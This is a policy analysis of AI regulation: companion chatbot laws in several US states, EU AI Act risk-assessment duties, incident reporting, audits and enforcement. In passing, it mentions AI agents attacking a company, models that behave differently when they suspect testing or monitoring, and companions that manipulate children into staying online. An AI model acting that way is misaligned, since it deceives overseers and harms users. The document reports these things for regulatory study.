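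It is hard to defend a definition of a reportable incident that leaves out hundreds of AI agents attacking another company. A regulator would want that kind of warning before something worse happens. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours wouldn't have produced a report either, because it applies only to incidents in the same four categories.

Even when an incident qualifies, the public may learn very little. CalMatters (2025) observed that California's transparency measures don't give the public full visibility. Incident reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes names. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker. But it also means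 that outsiders can't tell from public records how many incidents developers reported in 2026.

### Readers other than consumers

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is about information that individuals need for their own decisions. The Midas Project, which wasn't choosing a coding assistant, could spend days on a document that hardly any customer would open. The usual defence of reporting duties is that a few expert readers are enough if they can alert a court, a regulator or the press to a problem.

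*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), applies this argument to companion chatbots. It finds that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting, and that a shortage of public data delayed action on social media. It therefore recommends mandatory transparency, so that researchers can gather evidence and legislators can write better rules. Rather than wait for that evidence, JCOTS recommends measures against the most extreme harms at the same time, which avoids the danger that disclosure becomes a substitute for them.

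Compulsory reports also made Bennear's study of planning laws possible, because the study relied on the federal register of toxic releases. The register's figures described the pollution that the laws were meant to reduce, even if few neighbours of a plant may ever have consulted them.

A referral count measures how often a safeguard is triggered, not how much harm occurs. If referrals in Oregon rise after 2027, a researcher won't know whether operators are finding more people in danger, raising more false alarms or serving more people in crisis. The argument for reporting is therefore much weaker for these counts than for reporting in general. It would apply to them too if operators also had to report each model's detection and false alarm rates.

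Courts may find other records more useful. A family suing over a suicide could use a published protocol to show what the operator had said it would do. SB 1119 also requires operators to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This requirement applies if the operator has alerted a parent to a suicide threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Unlike an annual total, these records would show how the chatbot responded to that child.

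The Hugging Face attack shows how information about an incident can lead to proposals for new rules. After the details became public, California held its hearing, and later in August OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But no law required anyone to report the information, so the episode supports disclosure more than it supports the current mandate. A company with a less public incident could have kept quiet. Extending the definition to serious attacks that hurt nobody would make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. New York's new office could propose this in the yearly reports it begins in 2028, which must include any changes to the law it recommends.

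## Risk assessment and risk management under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to look for risks, act on what it finds and keep looking for as long as the system is in use. Article 27 requires some organisations that use these systems to do their own assessment. Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

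### Whether a companion chatbot is high-risk

A companion chatbot that only exchanges text is normally not high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and doesn't specifically include language-based companions. The list does include emotion recognition, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a voice or a face. A companion intended to do this during voice or video calls could be high-risk, but one that infers mood from typed words is outside this category. One of the Commission's examples is a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood, which is high-risk even if nobody else sees the result.

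Because the category covers intentions as well as emotions, an operator that trained its AI companion to detect suicidal intent in a user's voice would probably bring the product under Article 9, whereas a competitor that ignored tone of voice would not. The heavier duties give companies a reason not to build the feature, though they may well be right for something so intrusive. The guidelines may still change, since EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

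General assistants can also come under Article 9. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials suggest such uses. An assistant that someone also uses as a confidant could therefore be subject to Article 9 because employers can use it for hiring, while an app sold only as an AI girlfriend is not.

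The provider of a text-only companion must still tell users that they are talking to an AI and obey the bans in Article 5. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's view that providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. A provider can hardly judge that likelihood without testing, so the ban implies a modest duty to assess it, although it doesn't require a record or specify what to test.

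Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no framework specific to AI companions but that its data protection and online platform laws may also apply. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced by a Sciences Po law clinic with the European consumer organisation BEUC, combined legal research with tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It found EU law promising but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency.

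### The Article 9 cycle

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process". The table applies this process to an AI companion that infers users' moods from their voices.

| Step | What Article 9 requires | Example for a voice companion |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use | A user says she means to kill herself and refuses a crisis line |
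| Evaluate | Estimate the risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse | A 14-year-old uses an app sold to adults |
| Adopt measures | Reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the rest, and inform and train deployers | Train the model to stay with the subject; add a human reviewer; warn care homes that buy it |
| Test | Test before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | Run scripted conversations in which the user refuses help |
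| Monitor | Evaluate other risks that appear in data gathered after release | Users who refuse help talk for longer and later each night |
| Repeat | Review and update throughout the system's life | The provider replaces the model |

Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. The article is slightly unclear about misuse. It requires providers to adopt measures against the risks they identified in intended use, which, read alone, would exclude the case of the 14-year-old. But a later paragraph refers to all the risks in the cycle, so the duty seems to cover misuse too.

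A more serious limit is that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves gaps where harm comes from real-world interactions the provider didn't foresee. The provider of an AI companion can't do much about a user's loneliness, but it can change how the companion responds to it.

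*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes a related problem, which it calls emergent vulnerabilities. Someone may be well when she downloads the app and become dependent on it over several months, so the provider can't fully describe vulnerable users in advance. No test before release would include her. The provider might identify her in the monitoring step if it tracks how people's use changes over time and doesn't only score single replies.

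### A version that drops the subject sooner

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind its voice companion. Both versions offer a crisis line as soon as a user mentions suicide, so both would satisfy a crisis referral rule. In 97% of test conversations where the user declines, the old version then asks whether she is safe, compared with 85% for the new version. Such a difference is realistic, since Nepal and colleagues found in their audit that behaviour after a refusal can change a good deal between releases.

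Under a referral rule, the provider has no reason to run this test. Under Article 9, a provider that had identified refusals as a foreseeable risk would have to test for them before release. If it had set its threshold at 95%, the new version would fail, and a thousand test conversations would be more than enough to show this. The provider would then have to change the model, add another safeguard or explain why it was releasing the version anyway.

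Rarer failures take more tests to find. If a dangerous reply occurs in 1% of conversations, 300 independent tests have only about a 5% chance of finding none. A provider whose 300 tests find none can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs roughly 3,000 tests with no dangerous replies. If 1,500 users a year have the kind of conversation tested, a 1% rate means 15 dangerous replies a year, and a 0.1% rate means one or two. Article 9 requires a threshold but doesn't specify which of these rates would be low enough.

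The calculation is also valid only if the scripted users resemble real ones. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that some behave differently when they expect monitoring. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from the calculation alone.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The risk remaining after these measures must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this or what level of risk is acceptable, so the provider initially decides. The provider might argue that 85% is enough, or that users dislike repeated questions about their safety.

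*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable. It supported amendments to include reasonableness, costs and benefits, more involvement of affected people and guidance from regulators. The final text relaxed the requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" to as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must still be "acceptable", which Article 9 does not define.

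The words "technically feasible" do restrict the provider in this example. Its own previous model asked about safety in 97% of conversations, so it can't easily claim that a companion is unable to do this. It would need a better argument, perhaps evidence that more users closed the app when the questions continued. The duty to define thresholds in advance also prevents it from choosing 80% as its target after seeing the 85% result, though it could have chosen 80% at the start.

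Both restrictions work best when a product gets worse, and do much less about a danger that every version has shared. If all of a provider's companions have encouraged dependence, no earlier version shows that the provider could have built a safer one, and the problem would count as normal under a threshold based on past performance.

Careful monitoring can also count against the provider, much as careful testing would under a capability test. Reed, Austria and colleagues (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026) see the same problem in risk management generally. Article 9 makes ignorance a weaker excuse because monitoring is part of the duty, but the provider still largely chooses how much to look for.

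### Assessments by the organisations that use a system

*Article 27* of the AI Act, as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The duty covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to set prices for life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists healthcare, education and social services as examples of these public services.

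An ordinary companion app sold to the public would therefore not need this assessment, but a care home that gave its residents the mood-sensing voice companion would probably have to carry one out. The home would have to describe how and how often it would use the companion, which groups of residents might be affected, what specific harm they faced, who would oversee the companion, and what the home would do if something went wrong, including how residents could complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products.

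The care home's assessment under Article 27 could catch risks that the provider would miss, because the home knows that half its residents have dementia and that nobody is on duty in the corridor after ten. But the home depends on the provider to tell it how the model behaves, and it may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. It must update its answers if it considers them out of date, but it may never realise that they are if the provider changes the model without explaining the consequences. Article 27 requires the home to notify the authority, but not to get its approval before using the companion.

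### The most capable models

*Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that these duties became enforceable in August 2026. They do not apply to a companion operator that builds on another company's model.

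The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and can spread at scale. Help with biological weapons fits this definition well. Emotional dependence fits less well, because a small model can also keep a lonely person talking, and a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. The Commission could answer that advanced models are better at keeping people talking and that the definition mentions public health, and either argument might succeed.

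Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice until a European standard replaces it. Those that don't follow the Code have to show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the Code's chapter on safety and security, which requires signatories to work out what systemic risks a model's capabilities could create. Whatever the answer, they must always assess four risks:

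- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- offensive cyber operations;
- harmful manipulation.

A signatory therefore can't leave manipulation out of its assessment, as SB 53 would allow.

Signatories must test the model in the ways people will use it, for example as an agent that works with tools over a long task. They must also model how harm might occur, estimate its size, keep monitoring after release and involve independent outside evaluators. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they define risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities and add a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is too high, they must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. These duties are much more specific than Article 9, although signatories have considerable discretion in applying them.

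The Code also requires each signatory to assign four roles within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must describe these roles in its published safety framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A poor test result just before a launch won't delay it unless someone with authority is responsible for responding to the result. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which will be much harder to verify than whether the roles have been assigned.

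### Accuracy and robustness in AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues examined whether the Act's requirements suit AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently. Accuracy assumes that there is a correct answer. An agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there is no single correct allocation. There is also no single correct reply to a widower who can't sleep. The consistency requirement doesn't help much, because evaluators usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness.

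Robustness, meaning stable behaviour as conditions change, is more promising, but the Act mainly associates it with technical faults and backup systems. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. A backup system wouldn't have prevented this, because the algorithms hadn't malfunctioned.

In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Its performance with one group of users was a poor guide to its performance with the next, which is a reason to doubt approvals of AI companions based on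 scripted conversations.

As written, the duties to manage risk adapt better than the accuracy requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a partial corrective because the risk management it requires continues after release, and they consider the Code comparatively comprehensive and adaptive. They expect the Code to work less well when an agent drifts gradually into a bad strategy than when it commits a single harmful act. A companion that becomes slightly more possessive each week would be an example of gradual drift. These are lawyers' judgments about the texts and don't measure whether anyone is safer.

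### Tests that the law doesn't define

Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not define it. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, find the same pattern in American guidance, where officials explain why companies should evaluate AI but rarely how. They consider this understandable because a detailed legal test would be fragile and soon obsolete. But each provider must then define its own test while experts still disagree about the methods.

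El Filali and Bedar report that the format of a prompt, or even the spacing of the text, can shift a model's score considerably. Two providers could therefore each report that their AI companion responds safely in 95% of conversations and mean quite different things by it.

Benchmarks that once drove progress for years may now last only months before the best models master them. El Filali and Bedar quote Ofir Press, who created a well-known coding benchmark, as saying that a benchmark is already dead if the best model scores 80% when the benchmark is released. Press wants the best models to start between 0.1% and 10%.

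That advice is sensible for measuring capability, but a safety test has a different purpose. A provider wants its companion to pass nearly every conversation about suicide. Even when all products do, the test can still show that a new version is worse than the last. El Filali and Bedar call this use non-regression testing, in which the change between versions is more informative than the score itself. An old test can stay useful for this for years if companies don't train their models specifically to pass it. Providers also need new tests for new dangers, and Article 9's requirement to update the cycle gives a regulator grounds to insist on them.

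### What companies write down

The high-risk duties won't apply before December 2027, so the best evidence about filed assessments comes from the regulation of online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design and algorithms create. Britain's Online Safety Act imposes comparable duties, and its regulator, Ofcom, has reviewed the first year's assessments. Reed and colleagues report that Ofcom found many providers had omitted important information about governance and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

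These are basic omissions of the kind that the Code's rules on responsibility address, and they suggest that companies need more than a general instruction to assess their risks. Companies may improve on their first attempts under a new law, and a missing name doesn't prove that the analysis was poor.

Under the platform laws, even a flexible duty to assess risk can also fail to cover a harmful product when technology changes. Reed and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act rests on the assumption that one user supplies the content and another requests it. An AI companion's messages come from the operator's own model, so they fit this assumption badly. Britain's law is wider but has a similar gap. When Ofcom investigated the platform X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine how X had assessed the risk of users encountering them there, but it had no power to investigate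 the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service.

Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funded, also criticise the AI Act for specifying processes in so much detail that compliance becomes box-ticking. The criticism seems fair for record-keeping but less so for Article 9, which lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds. Symbolic compliance with Article 9 is more likely to mean choosing a test that is easy to pass.

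Deng and colleagues found in their review that companies have begun to consult users and outside experts, often with friction, but still concentrate on a model's outputs. To improve assessments, the review recommends looking at the whole system and the organisation around it, and it calls for regulators to prioritise real accountability over procedure. For a companion, that would mean bringing in clinicians before anyone settles the list of risks. However, the evidence is mostly American. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while 38.5% included participants from Britain or the rest of Europe.

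### What an auditor can check

Outside checks are becoming more common. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The Code of Practice already gives outside evaluators a role, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that its mandatory external evaluations take place only at set intervals, so they may not detect misuse that develops over a long period.

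An auditor can still learn a lot without a fixed benchmark. File dates show whether the company chose its threshold before or after it saw the results. The auditor can check that the company tested the version it released, including any filters and hidden instructions, and can rerun some of the tests. Testing the model on conversations the company hasn't seen would show whether it had merely learned the old ones. Complaints and incident records may describe dangers missing from the list of risks.

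An annual audit stays useful longer if it examines how the company handled each release that year, as well as testing the current model, because the company will probably make its next decisions the same way.

The auditor can't prove that the list of risks is complete, or conclude from Article 9 alone that 95% is safe enough and 80% isn't. A competitor's better result would at least show what is technically feasible. The most useful request may be for examples of releases that the company delayed or changed because of an assessment. If there are none after several years, either its models have been remarkably safe or its thresholds have been too easy to meet, and the auditor should check the thresholds first.

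## How duties are enforced and updated

An auditor who finds that a company's safety thresholds are too easy to meet can report the problem, but only a regulator or a court can make the company change them. If the duty itself is out of date, someone with the power to rewrite it must also act.

### Private suits and attorneys general

California and Oregon let injured people sue operators, New York leaves enforcement of its companion law to the attorney general, and Washington allows both.

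| State | Who can sue | What they must show besides a violation | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Injured people | Injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon | Injured people | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Same as California |
| Washington | Injured people; attorney general | For private suits, injury to business or property | For private suits, actual damages, which a court may triple within a $25,000 cap |
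| New York | Attorney general | No injury needed | Up to $15,000 a day |

Section 2 of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's law and the California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) both provide statutory damages of $1,000, a set sum that a claimant can recover without proving a loss of that size. Section 6 of the Washington State Legislature's chatbot bill sets no amount and relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which offers actual damages. The overview in Gluck's comparison wrongly lists Washington alongside California as having statutory damages, and Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* also expects them in Washington. Morgan Lewis (2026) describes Washington's remedy correctly.

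Washington's chatbot law makes one part of a private suit easier. A Washington court opinion published by FindLaw explains that a claimant under the state's Consumer Protection Act must prove an unfair or deceptive act, that it occurred in trade or commerce, that it affects the public interest, that the claimant was injured, and that the act caused the injury. Section 6 of the chatbot law declares that any violation meets the first three conditions, but the claimant still has to prove injury and causation.

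Suppose a 15-year-old in Oregon talks to her AI companion for three and a half hours every Saturday, and the operator knows her age but never sends the required break reminder. She misses 52 reminders in a year. Oregon's law doesn't define a "violation", as Morgan Lewis points out, so a court might award her $52,000 if it counts every missed reminder, or $1,000 if it counts the operator's failure once. But she would first have to show that the missing reminders injured her, and there is little evidence that reminders help anyone.

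In Washington, she would need to show that the violation caused her a financial loss. If it led her to spend $400 on gifts for the companion, she could recover that amount, or up to $1,200 if the court tripled the award. New York's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day over missing notices, almost $5.5 million for the year, without finding an injured user, but might choose to pursue more urgent cases instead.

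Oregon's reporting duty is especially hard to enforce. Miller Nash notes that the law does not provide for enforcement by the attorney general, whereas in Washington, according to Hunton, the attorney general can act alongside private claimants. An Oregon operator that never publishes its yearly count of referrals breaks the law, but a user is unlikely to lose money or be injured as a result, so probably nobody could sue.

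### Proving a missing reminder or an unreasonable safeguard

A missing reminder is easy to prove. A tester opens an account with a birth date that makes the user 15, keeps a conversation going for a little over three hours and records the screen. If no reminder appears, the recording provides most of the evidence needed, and the operator's logs can show whether other users also didn't get one. The parties may still dispute whether a pause in the conversation restarted the three-hour count.

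Proving that a safeguard was unreasonable takes much more evidence than proving that an operator broke a prescriptive rule. A transcript in which a companion chatbot begs a child not to log off shows only that the safeguard failed once. The claimant also needs to know how often it failed, whether the operator had tested for the problem, what a fix would have cost and what competitors were doing. Most of this evidence is in the operator's files. An attorney general can usually demand documents before filing a case, but a family often has to wait until its suit survives a motion to dismiss. Private suits therefore work better for prescriptive rules than for "reasonable measures" clauses, which need an enforcer with investigative powers.

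No reported judgment or penalty appears to be based on New York's or California's companion law so far, and Oregon's and Washington's laws don't take effect until January 2027. Tobey and colleagues report that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs continue to file cases over self-harm, violence and emotional dependency that they attribute to chatbots. Such cases can rely on other laws. Megan Garcia used product liability, negligence and consumer protection law to sue Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, before any of the companion laws was in force.

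The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also relies on older law. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, so it doesn't need a chatbot statute. If a company advertises that its chatbot refers every suicidal user to a crisis line, but its own tests show that the chatbot often doesn't, the claim may be deceptive regardless of which model the chatbot uses. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

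Deception law is therefore durable, but a company that promises little gives the FTC fewer statements to challenge. This is another reason to require operators to publish their crisis protocols. The subpoenas don't show that either company broke the law.

### How Colorado's draft rules turn an output rule into a process duty

*Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents who wanted a stronger law complained about the duty to take "reasonable measures" in Colorado's chatbot law. They said the duty, which covers simulated emotional dependence, leaves too much to the technology companies. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has tried to make the duty more definite. The law doesn't require him to write rules, but he believed they would clarify what operators must do, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making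 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists four main factors for judging whether measures were reasonable:

- whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors;
- whether the safeguards still worked after model updates, new features or changes to the safety systems;
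- whether the operator monitored the chatbot effectively and acted on users' reports;
- whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

The tests should cover six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging a child to keep conversations secret and expressing loneliness to keep her talking. Documentation is a factor in a separate rule on "technically feasible" measures against sexual content rather than an item on this list, but an operator would still need records to prove that it had tested anything.

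Suppose two AI companions each tell a 14-year-old, once, that nobody else will ever understand her. The first companion's operator had tested for such statements after its last model update, found them in 3% of test conversations and reduced that to 0.1% within a week. The second's operator had tested nothing since launch. The statute governs responses, and these two are identical, but under the draft factors the second operator would probably face enforcement and the first would not.

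Judging the clause this way should make it more durable, because an operator couldn't rely on last year's results after changing the model. An enforcer would also know which records to ask for. But operators could choose easy tests, or test only for the six listed behaviours. For example, a companion that brings up a grandfather's illness whenever a girl tries to go to bed does none of the six. The draft introduces its list with "including", so a regulator could still argue that a careful operator would have looked further.

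The factors for sexual content also include whether the operator considered alternatives, such as not deploying the service, and whether advances in technology warranted reassessing what was feasible. An operator's excuse for one generation of models might therefore not hold for the next.

Testing also affects which products the law covers. Some exemptions depend on whether a service is "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction". The draft would have the state consider whether safeguards kept working after updates, so an operator could lose an exemption because it stopped checking them.

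Other parts of the draft are highly prescriptive. On a screen, the AI notice for minors must stay visible throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. Adults must get a notice at their first interaction each day, then either every three hours or continuously. The draft defines a continuous interaction as one that can persist through pauses and across several threads or chatbot profiles, which would make it much harder for an operator to argue that a series of short conversations counts as separate interactions.

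The definition of an "evidence-based method" for detecting suicidal thoughts is less convincing. The draft requires researchers to have validated the method, but it names the Columbia scale as an example without requiring validation in chatbots.

The annual report may be the most adaptable part of Colorado's system. The statute lets the attorney general add metrics "necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards", so he could ask for detection and false alarm rates without new legislation. California's statute limits its yearly report to listed items.

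### Whether the Colorado rules are final

The rules were not final at the public hearing on October 26, 2026. The department had issued an interim draft on October 6, so some details of the August text may have changed. Under both versions, the rules would take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the law.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final text only shortly before that date and asked for at least twelve more months. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions. The objection is fair, especially since Weiser, who ran for governor in November, leaves the attorney general's office in January whatever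 the result.

Business groups at the hearing also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) says the rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Tobey and colleagues think the final version could influence how regulators and courts outside Colorado read similar wording.

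### How Colorado repealed its assessment duties

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required deployers to run risk management programmes and carry out yearly impact assessments.

None of this took effect. The start date was June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Such an order pauses enforcement during a case and doesn't settle whether the law is valid. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which EPIC says removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

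The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the remaining requirements. From January 2027, deployers must tell people when they use an automated system for these decisions and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse result. People can ask to see and correct their data and can request human review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible.

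If a woman is refused a flat because a scoring tool wrongly matches her to a former tenant who owed rent, the new law lets her find out why and correct the record. It does less for applicants whom the tool consistently scores too low using accurate data. Each of them sees only their own rejection, and the law no longer requires the assessment that might have revealed the pattern.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the old requirements burdensome, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) denies that the new law severely weakens the earlier protections, citing the law's changes to scope and liability. Colorado's experience can't show whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination, because no company ever had to complete one. The new law still requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, a modest process duty that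 suits changing technology.

The legislature passed both 2026 laws in May. It dropped testing and assessment duties for hiring tools, then required "reasonable measures" for chatbots. Under the attorney general's draft, testing would largely determine whether those measures are reasonable.

### How the EU updates its AI Act

The EU can add detail to the AI Act or change it in several ways.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Effect |
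|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Following it creates a presumption of compliance with the duties it covers |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Explain how it reads the Act, without binding the courts |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Changes binding text, but only where the Act allows |
| Amendment | Parliament and the Council | Can change any part of the Act |

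Standards are particularly important for process duties because an engineer testing a system under Article 9 needs to know what counts as a sufficient test. Once the EU has published a reference to a suitable standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. The standard can be revised as methods improve, without a change to Article 9.

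Delegated acts are faster than amendments but narrower. The Commission can use one to change the compute threshold for the most capable models, or to add high-risk uses within areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education. Companionship isn't a listed area, so bringing text-based companions under Article 9 would probably take an amendment, as would adding a new practice to the bans in Article 5.

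The Digital Omnibus, the amendment in force since July 27, 2026, added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since December 2. The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety rules.

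The ban was easier to apply quickly because it identifies a practice to stop. A company that sells a nudification app can tell that the ban applies to it without a technical standard. The high-risk duties cover many industries, and they were postponed partly because the standards were delayed. Europe's process duties were written to be flexible, but companies and regulators still needed a lot of detail before they could use them.

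The ban also shows the usual weakness of specific rules. Lawmakers added it only after the apps had become a known problem, and the next harmful use may need another amendment. But the wording should still work fairly well as models change, because it depends on what the pictures show and not on how a system produces them.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to process duties. Few politicians wanted to defend nudification apps, while many companies wanted relief from expensive compliance. Goodwin links both the EU delay and Colorado's repeal to concerns about overregulation. In these two cases, at least, broad process duties were less durable in practice than bans on a recognisable harm because they were politically easier to postpone or remove before they took effect.

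### Free speech objections in the United States

The First Amendment restricts a state's power to compel speech as well as to prohibit it. First Amendment objections differ for notices, assessments and limits on what a chatbot says.

A plain AI notice is probably the safest disclosure to require. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" is factual and hard to dispute. A reminder to take a break is closer to advice, and an operator might dispute whether the statement that a companion cannot feel emotion is uncontroversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against notices California required pregnancy centres to give. An operator could also argue that *Zauderer* concerns commercial speech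 and shouldn't apply within a private conversation.

Compelled assessments are harder to defend in court when they concern content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, then plan how to reduce the risk. The court reasoned that this made companies give opinions on speech and act as censors. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* the same year, it ruled against requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

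The court in *NetChoice* suggested that a duty to measure other kinds of risk might be acceptable. California's SB 1119 would be easier to defend if its assessments measured how often a chatbot fails to refer a suicidal child for help than if they identified which lawful conversations are bad for children. The court's rulings also bind federal trial courts in Oregon and Washington, so legislators there have reason to draft with similar care.

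Courts haven't settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is. If higher courts decide that it is, states will have to justify limits that depend on what a chatbot says. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, would help operators challenge those limits. States have a stronger position on sexual material because the Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

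Washington's clause on manipulative techniques falls between these cases. The state could argue that the clause regulates a sales tactic aimed at children. That argument is more plausible for an AI companion that asks for paid gifts than for one that praises a teenager too much.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state AI laws, a power called preemption, but it hasn't done so for the companion chatbot laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so operators still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

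Transformer reported in December 2026 that none of the three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and a later bill could take a different approach.

The 2025 order also said that the administration's proposed national law should leave state child safety protections in place. This exception would help preserve the parts of the companion laws written for minors, but it offers less protection to duties that cover users of any age, such as New York's AI notice and crisis referral. A future federal law might therefore keep a state's rules for minors and remove them for adults.
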